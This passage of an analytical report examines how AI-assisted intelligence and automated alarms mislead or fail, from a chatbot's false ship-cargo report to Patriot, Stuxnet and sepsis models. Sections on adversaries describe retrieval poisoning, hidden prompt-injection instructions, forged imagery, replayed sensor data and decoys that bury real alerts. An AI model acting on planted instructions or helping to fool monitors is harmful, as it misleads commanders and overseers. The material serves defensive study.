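4. The report circulated, and commanders treated it as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Officials examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

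Some of these steps have fewer sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN at length. Two sources described the boarding party, and one of them and another person said aircraft were in the air. Only one source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but nobody can know whether it would have led to fighting.

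CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *美媒：误判中国船只所载货物，AI险惹大祸* (尧, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's article, points out that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. No public account appears to explain why officials went back to the underlying intelligence just before the operation. The review may have been a required safeguard that worked, though very late, or it may have happened only because one person had doubts, in which case the outcome depended on luck. It is also not known whether a cancellation reached everyone who had received the report.

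The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. They also asked about any undisclosed failures of AI-assisted targeting, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter relies on public reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's story. No findings from such an investigation appear to be public.

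CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching them. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give leading AI models to all three million of its military and civilian staff.

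### How a report loses its doubts

Qualifications are easy to drop each time someone rewrites a report, because the sentences still read well without them. The wording in the table is invented because the text of the real report is secret.

| Stage | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted call | "The pumps for the plant are on board." | |
| Chatbot's answer | "The cargo may include vacuum pumps, which can be used in uranium enrichment." | The chatbot has guessed the type of pump |
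| Formatted report | "We assess that the vessel is carrying uranium enrichment components." | "May" has gone, along with any innocent use |
| Commander's briefing | "Ship carrying nuclear weapons components." | Nothing indicates that this is an assessment, or what it is based on |

Each version is fairly close to the one before it, but the last makes a claim that nobody on the call made. Caveats can disappear quickly even if each writer is careful. If each rewrite has an 80 percent chance of keeping a particular caveat (an invented figure), the caveat has a 51 percent chance of surviving three rewrites and a 33 percent chance of surviving five.

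Language models have made this kind of error in experiments. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for conclusions broader than the originals, such as a finding about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in human-written ones. Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more. Because the study used scientific texts, and its models are now old, its percentages do not apply directly to military reports in late 2026.

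Long-standing rules for US intelligence agencies, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. But analysts can follow these rules only if they know what a conclusion is based on. A chatbot that merges web pages and intercepts into one answer may hide that information from the analyst and later readers.

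The standard format may also have made the ship report more convincing. Schuler notes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A properly completed report was once modest evidence that a trained person had worked through the material, but a language model can produce the same headings and careful tone without that work.

People lose details in rewriting too. CNN wrote that officials discovered the problem in an analyst's report, but The Jerusalem Post wrote that an analyst discovered it. The newspaper also turned CNN's three sources into four by attributing the news about the aircraft to "the two other sources", although CNN had said that one person described both the aircraft and the boarding party.

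A missing detail may have contributed to a far worse error in the same war, a US strike in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people. According to the senators' letter, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human error. The case is therefore weak evidence of an AI failure, but it shows why notes in the records need to reach the person choosing the target.

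### One source that looks like several

Once a report is in circulation, other offices may repeat it in their own summaries. A commander who receives three documents may then believe that three sources agree. The same arithmetic applies as for sensors with a common fault. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, someone who treats *k* copies of a report as independent will calculate:

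odds that the claim is true = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (*h* / *f*)^*k*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 suspect ships carries nuclear components, and that analysts report such a cargo for 90 percent of those ships and 1 percent of the others. After one report, the chance that the claim is true is 8 percent. Copies of that report don't change the chance, but someone who mistakes a second copy for confirmation will put it at 89 percent, and someone who also counts a third will put it at 99.9 percent.

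Human sources have exploited this weakness before. Ahead of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The US presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure reported in 2005 that the Defense Department had distributed almost 100 reports based on his claims. A second source appeared to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that this second man was a fabricator, but his claims stayed in the reports that other analysts were using and went into the national intelligence estimate that October.

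Language models can make repetition harder to recognise because they can express one claim in many different ways. Two reports that paraphrase the same claim look like the work of two analysts, whereas identical sentences would suggest a common origin. Readers need to know where each report's information came from to tell whether it independently confirms the claim or repeats it.

### How an adversary could plant the conclusion

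In the ship case, the chatbot combined classified intercepts with public information. An adversary would find it very hard to alter intercepts already in US computers, but anyone can publish false information about a ship.

Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and public websites display this data. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa to the approaches of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. Someone had falsified the tracks, but nobody has publicly established who. Crews also type some AIS fields themselves, so an AI tool that reads those fields is reading text the crew can choose. In early 2024, crews in the Red Sea used the destination field to say that they were Chinese or that their ships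 had no link to Israel, hoping to avoid Houthi attacks.

False web pages can also influence chatbots, though estimates of how often vary. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories spread by a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found that only 5 percent of responses from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on subjects with little other coverage. These low rates are less reassuring for intelligence work, because there may be almost no reliable public information about a subject like one cargo ship's manifest.

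Attackers can succeed much more often if they know the question in advance. *PoisonedRAG*, a 2025 security conference paper by Wei Zou and colleagues, tested models that search a collection of documents before answering. The researchers wrote five false texts for each chosen question and added them to a collection of millions. The models then gave the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time. A real adversary would have to guess what an analyst will ask and get the texts into a collection that the tool searches. Drawing attention to the ship first might make the question easier to guess.

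Forged images could make a false report seem to be backed by direct observation. In an experiment described in *Deep fake geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues used AI to generate false satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, with the visual features of Seattle or Beijing. A commander would probably compare such an image with pictures from government satellites if time allowed, but an analyst's summary may mention only that "imagery" supports the claim.

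An adversary could also hide instructions in a document, the prompt injection described earlier. People have already tried this outside the laboratory. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text or extremely small type, telling AI reviewers to praise the papers. Nikkei did not measure whether the instructions worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

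The check that stopped the boarding would work better against some of these methods than others.

| Origin of the false conclusion | What officials would find in the underlying material |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's own mistake | No support for the claim |
| Hidden instruction | No support for the claim, and perhaps the instruction itself |
| Planted web pages or ship data | Support, but only from sources that outsiders can alter |
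| Forged satellite image | What appears to be direct support, until someone obtains a separate image |

Officials who ask another chatbot to examine the material could get the same false answer. If they read it themselves, they need to know which parts came from public sources.

Secrecy protects these tools less than it protects missile detectors. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's in-house AI tools are mostly repackaged commercial products, according to 尧's summary. If so, an adversary could test planted material on the public version and adjust it until it produced the desired answer. Adversaries already work with the same kind of data. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to build software that identified and tracked US naval forces from public information. That user was gathering intelligence rather than planting it, and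 no case of an adversary causing a false US intelligence report through a chatbot appears to be public.

### Why people accept the machine's answer

A false report does less harm if its readers question it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a false warning, or to overlook a real danger because the machine gave no warning.

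Early experiments showed that people can miss events an automated aid fails to report and act on false alerts it displays. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who relied on it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. In a related 1998 simulation, Mosier and colleagues showed professional pilots a false engine-fire message while the other instruments indicated a healthy engine. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. An operator's sincere memory of having checked is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

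Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment set in a military context, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change it. The researchers varied the description of the adviser so that some participants believed it was highly competent and others did not.

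People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered. The participants were members of the public and a wrong answer had no consequences, so the results are better evidence of how knowledge influences trust than of how often an officer would accept a false warning.

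Defense One (2026) discussed two early-2026 studies of chatbots as warnings for the military. In one, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant answered correctly. In their first experiment, correct AI answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and wrong ones lowered it by 15. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not remove the effect. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical reliance "cognitive surrender".

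Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths at Princeton asked 557 people to find the rule behind sequences of numbers with help from a chatbot. The chatbot's ordinary behaviour made participants more confident but no more likely to find the rule, because it tended to offer examples that fitted what they already believed. An analyst who suspects that a ship is carrying nuclear cargo could encounter the same problem, because asking about nuclear cargo can lead the chatbot to look for signs of it.

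Experienced people do not always trust machines too much, though few published experiments use serving officers or intelligence analysts. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) compared forecasts by 70 US national security professionals with those of the general public. The professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate because the advice was good. Scepticism towards all AI reports would reduce the damage from a manipulated one but would also cause people to ignore accurate ones.

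None of these studies can establish why the analyst in the ship case missed the mistake. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but so are time pressure and the difficulty of checking a manifest from a distant headquarters.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides better-documented evidence from combat. US Patriot batteries, which use radar and highly automated software to shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two allied planes. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and the second was a US Navy Hornet on 2 April. Three airmen died. Both shootdowns were accidents, and the software used programmed rules rather than machine learning.

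After an inquiry, Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules covered many missiles used around the world, not just those that Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew asked the aircraft's transponder for identification and received no reply, probably because of a fault on the plane. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited access to other units' information.

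The crew had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) describes the crew as insufficiently trained. More specifically, the inquiry found that they had completed their training, but that it had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms.

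In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the largely automatic system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriots engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft in view of up to 60 batteries, even a very unlikely error could eventually kill someone. The panel recommended more operator control, better identification, and more information from other sensors.

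These inquiries found a combination of faults, so automation bias alone does not explain the shootdowns. The missing transponder reply seemed to confirm the software's mistaken classification, and the crew had no separate source that could easily contradict it. An adversary would try to recreate these conditions by giving a crew a convincing classification, apparent confirmation and very little time.

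### Whether training and experience help

Letting people experience a machine's failure is more effective than explaining that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 participants, who operated a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had encountered some of the aid's rare failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures were possible. Their checks were still incomplete, and the experience did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was too small to estimate the benefit precisely.

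Similarly, in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew the most about AI were less prone to automation bias than those who knew a little. This does not prove that training would have the same effect, because people who already know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. A short introduction could even be harmful if it gave staff enough confidence to use a tool but not enough knowledge to recognise its errors.

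People may also lose expertise when a machine does most of the work. Defense One quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to recognise rare exceptions. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation increases the need for expertise. Operators have to understand the situation well enough to overrule the system, but they get little routine practice in making such decisions.

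How an organisation uses its equipment also matters. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's automated air-defence system. They found that the Army had relied more heavily on automation, while the Navy kept closer human control and trained crews to adjust the system to each situation. But in December 2024, a month after the study was published, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. According to New Lines, the ship's crew had mistaken the plane for a Houthi missile.

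## How real alarms are lost without anyone noticing

People usually discover that an alarm was false when they respond to it, find nothing there and look for the cause. A missed alarm gives them nothing to investigate until harm occurs, because silence looks the same whether nothing is happening or the detector has failed.

Ordinary false alarms make this problem smaller by accident, since each one shows that the equipment still works. Suppose operators think there is a chance *q* that a detector has failed silently. If a working detector has false-alarm rate *f* and no real event occurs, then after *n* silent assessments:

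chance that the detector has failed = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*)^*n*)

The invented missile detector from the first section had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If operators initially see a 1 percent chance that it has failed, 50,000 assessments without an alarm should raise their estimate to about 60 percent, because a working detector would almost certainly have produced a false alarm by then. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million, the same 50,000 assessments would leave the estimate at about 1 percent. Reducing false alarms therefore makes a failed detector harder to notice.

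### Alarm software that stops: the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio to eight US states and Canada. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* calls it the largest outage in North American history. It was an accident, and IT World Canada reported that investigators found no evidence of sabotage.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost its alarms. Its control-room staff relied on conventional software to alert them when a line disconnected or a voltage went out of range. That afternoon the alarm program stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it.

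| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it, and the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over the stalled program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
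| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server. Its diagnostics show every program running, but the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | The second major line disconnects |
| 15:41 | The third major line disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working |

For most of those 88 minutes, accurate data about the grid still reached FirstEnergy's computers. Operators could have searched the displays by hand, but they did not know they needed to. Some screens, which normally refreshed within 3 seconds, took up to 59 seconds. Pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because the computer driving them had locked up, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

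Several people called with correct information, including staff at a nuclear plant and at neighbouring grid operators. FirstEnergy's operators discounted these warnings because their own system showed no problem. During the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers had rejected a false display because the sensors had detected nothing. The operators in Ohio reasoned in much the same way, but their system raised no alarm because a program had broken.

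The regional grid coordinator had separate alarms, and its staff missed them. Each alarm identified a circuit breaker, and staff had to look up which line it belonged to.

### Normal readings during an attack: Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software built to attack Iran's Natanz plant, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium. It targeted industrial control computers, not AI. Langner (2013) analysed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks in it.

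The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside uranium centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack. The recording went to the control room screens and any automatic alarm routines. A more sensitive alarm would have made no difference, because it would have received the same recorded readings.

According to Langner, the later attack, from 2009, suspended the normal control program while it changed the centrifuges' speed. Any display that took its data from the controller would have kept showing the last speed recorded before the attack. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so a frozen number would have looked right. Many accounts say that this attack used the same trick as the earlier one, but Langner says it did not.

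The attackers also seem to have limited the damage to avoid discovery. The earlier code monitored the centrifuges closely, and Langner infers that it was meant to wear them out gradually. Destroying hundreds at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that up to 10 percent of these centrifuges could break in an ordinary year, so some extra failures might not have stood out.

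The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute reports that a major problem affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner cautions that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause.

The deception covered only the data, and Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Software could also check for a looped recording by searching for exact repetition, which is rare in real measurements. An attacker who could generate fresh, realistic readings would get past that check.

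### A correct detection explained away: Opana

At Pearl Harbor the radar worked and its operators reported what they saw. On 7 December 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were on duty at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the Army was running its new radars there solely for training, and the morning's session ended at 7 a.m. The two men kept the set on so that Elliott could practise, and at 7:02 a large group of aircraft appeared about 137 miles away.

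According to the congressional Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, Lockard at first saw no need to report the contact because the session was over, but Elliott persuaded him. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre. Elliott then phoned on an ordinary line and reached a switchboard operator, who said that nobody was around and that he did not know what to do.

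A few minutes later Lieutenant Kermit Tyler called back. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* says he was on his second day of training. The staff who plotted radar contacts had just left, and the centre did not yet have anyone to identify aircraft. Tyler believed the radar had detected a group of American B-17 bombers due from the mainland, and told Lockard not to worry. Japanese aircraft began their attack at 7:50, about 40 minutes after Elliott's first call.

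The historian Gordon Prange blamed Lockard for not telling Tyler that the radar showed more than 50 planes. If Lockard did leave that out, Tyler lacked a detail that might have changed his mind. So many B-17s would have been a large part of the entire US fleet, which would have made his explanation implausible. *A bum rap for Pearl Harbor radar man Joe Lockard* (2011) disputes Prange's blame.

The B-17 flight gave the attackers cover by coincidence, but an adversary could deliberately strike when the defenders expect a friendly flight. Software that matches detections with schedules could make Tyler's mistake automatically, without anyone phoning to ask about the detection.

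### Filters and rankings that hide real events

A filter for false missile tracks classifies thousands of tracks a month as real or false before anyone sees them. Any real launches it wrongly removes add to those the detector has already missed. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 99 percent of launches and the filter passes 99 percent of those. Operators then see about 98 percent of launches, and nothing on their screens indicates the rest.

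A triage model, which ranks reports by urgency, can cause staff to miss a genuine report without deleting it. Suppose it ranks 1,000 reports in a shift and staff have time to read the top 50. The threshold for being read is then the score of the fiftieth report, which rises as more high-scoring reports arrive. An adversary who sends 50 decoys that outscore a genuine report could keep staff from reading it without altering the report or the model.

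Public measurements of lost alarms in military systems are hard to find. Hospitals have published much more about theirs, especially in predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, a health-records company, supplies hundreds of US hospitals with a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. In these studies, the model failed because of its design and how it was used, with no attacker involved.

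Researchers usually judge Epic's sepsis model by its AUROC. This is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an outside evaluation that found 0.63.

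Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much a sepsis model's evaluation results depend on which predictions are included. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
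| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians had also begun to react | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of cases, clinicians already suspected sepsis and had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could just reflect a suspicion the staff already had. When the researchers removed this advantage, the model missed four in five cases.

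Part of the drop occurred simply because hospitals have less data about a patient early in a stay. A simpler model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51. The study covered only one medical centre, but the problem it identified is general. A detector can do very well in a test by recognising events that people have already discovered.

AUROC alone cannot reveal this, because it does not account for when an alarm sounds. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from monitors meant to detect when a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself. A rule that raised the alarm only when a response reached its maximum length had an almost perfect AUROC, though by then there was nothing left to prevent. The paper's own test fixes the threshold in advance and separates alarms raised before the failure begins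 from those raised later.

### What the newer sepsis models achieve

TechTarget reports a 2026 review that put the average AUROC of Epic's sepsis model at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that the second version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version in four health systems, using about 227,000 patient visits. The model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before clinicians reacted. For patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

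These results leave out some of the hardest cases. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of the remaining cases, so the model gave advance warning of only about 42 percent of the total.

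Measures meant to spare staff from repeated alerts can also hide real ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied almost 32,000 hospital stays in the Boston area. The second version of the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a while, so the researchers simulated eight hours of muting after each alert. This lowered the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53, little better than chance.

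Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms silenced later alerts as sepsis approached. An adversary could exploit this kind of muting by triggering a harmless alarm and then attacking before alerts resume.

The Boston study used Epic's general model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on the hospitals' own records and found an AUROC of 0.84 for predictions over the next eight hours. The AUROC per patient was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when counting only predictions made before clinicians ordered the first lactate test, an early sign that they suspected sepsis. Local training seems to help, although the two studies covered different hospitals and used somewhat different methods.

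### Checking that silence means safety

The simplest way to notice that a detector has stopped is to have it send a regular status signal, and to sound an alarm at the receiving end if the signal doesn't arrive. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no such alarm for its alarm software.

A status signal's usefulness depends on where it comes from and who receives it. FirstEnergy's failing servers automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. The restarted server then passed its diagnostics at 15:08 but produced no alarms. A useful status signal would have to confirm that alarms can reach the operator's screen, not just that a program is running.

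An attacker can also record and replay status signals. Engineers can prevent this by sending the detector a new random number with each check and requiring a reply that only the holder of a secret key could calculate. The reply shows that the detector is present and responding, but the detector's input could still be false, so this check would not have exposed Stuxnet's recorded readings.

Operators can test more of the warning chain by inserting artificial events into live data. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons to check whether screeners notice them. If a detector catches all of 300 test events, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 events of that kind, because a detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching them all. This result does not apply to events that an adversary has designed to look different. Events inserted after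 the sensor also cannot reveal a problem in the sensor.

Inserting test events also creates risks. The false warning of 9 November 1979 began when a simulated attack entered NORAD's live display. A hidden label can prevent this by marking the event for removal before anyone acts on it. But an intruder who learned to attach that label to a real event could suppress the alarm, and one who could recognise the tests could let only those through.

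A log of discarded detections lets investigators find a missed event later, if someone reads it. Elliott and Lockard kept one at Opana. They took it back to camp because they were proud of detecting aircraft at such a distance, and gave it to their platoon commander. Its times, distances and bearings were enough to reconstruct the attackers' approach from the north and perhaps to guide the search for their carriers. Elliott told the Joint Committee that only men at his own camp asked him that day what he had seen.

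Random checks of such a log would rarely find a lost missile launch. The Space Force reported about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, and its proposed filter removed 80 percent of the false alarms in a study. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter also discarded 1 in 100 real launches. About 1 in 96,000 discarded tracks would then be real, so someone who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding a real one.

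A more efficient check is to take launches confirmed by other sources and look for each one in the log. This would catch a filter that loses ordinary test launches. It would miss a disguised launch that no other source had detected, and an intruder who could edit the log could remove the evidence.

A second detector with a low threshold can catch weak signals that the main one rejects, though it also raises many more false alarms. It also needs its own data source, because if two alarm programs at Natanz had been fed the same recording, neither would have raised an alarm.

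Dutta and colleagues tested a sepsis model that, at a low threshold, caught 82 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19 percent of other patients. Among 1,000 patients, about 29 would develop sepsis. Staff would have to check about 211 people to find 24 of them, and the model would miss the other five.

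## What frequent false alarms do to the people who must respond

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more real events but gives the people who must respond more false alarms. After many alarms that needed no action, people may respond more slowly or not at all, which is called *alarm fatigue*. An adversary could try to cause it by triggering false alarms until people stop responding, and then attacking. The chance of success depends on how often the alarms come, how burdensome it is to respond, and what other information people can check. Most evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals and weather warnings, where the false alarms were ordinary errors rather than attacks.

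### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways people depend on a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means carrying on with other work while the system is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed hazards only reliance. If a system often gave false alarms but never missed a hazard, people could ignore many of its alarms and still trust its silence completely.

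Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of its safe range in half of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, so only 56 percent of its alarms were real. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

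False alarms greatly reduced compliance. Students who had experienced them took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds on the same trials for those with no alarm. Missed alarms did not have this effect, as students in the fourth group, whose alarm sometimes failed to sound, responded in 0.37 seconds when it did.

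False alarms also reduced reliance, even though the third group's alarm never missed a failure and students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. During silent periods, these students did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already seen signs of this in a drone simulation (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*), where eye tracking showed that frequent false alerts drew pilots' attention to the raw data and away from their other tasks.

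Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also consider a simpler explanation, that students looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alarm.

Relying less on an alarm can be useful if an adversary is trying to suppress it. Students whose alarm often missed failures accepted its silence during a failure only 5 percent of the time, because they were watching the gauge themselves. This protection works only if people can see the underlying data and have time to look at it. Checking also came easily in the experiment because a failure occurred every minute on average. An officer who might wait an entire career for a real attack has much less reason to keep checking.

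### What happens in hospitals

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. Of the total, 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

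Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of dangerous heart rhythms. They judged 88.8 percent of them false. One patient accounted for 45 percent of the alarms they checked, because the monitor could not reliably detect the patient's weak heart signal in the leads it was using. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical patient's monitor. About 97 percent of alarms for one kind of slow rhythm were false, compared with 32 percent of those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood.

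A correct alarm may still require no action. Excluding one unusual patient, the team found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these alarms were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. They also describe a patient's death that was publicised in 2010. Low-heart-rate alarms sounded repeatedly before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working that day remembered hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Such cases show that people can miss a real alarm among many others, but not how often this happens.

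Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours using cameras in patients' rooms. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They then compared this time with how many alarms from the same patient had needed no action in the previous two hours.

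| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
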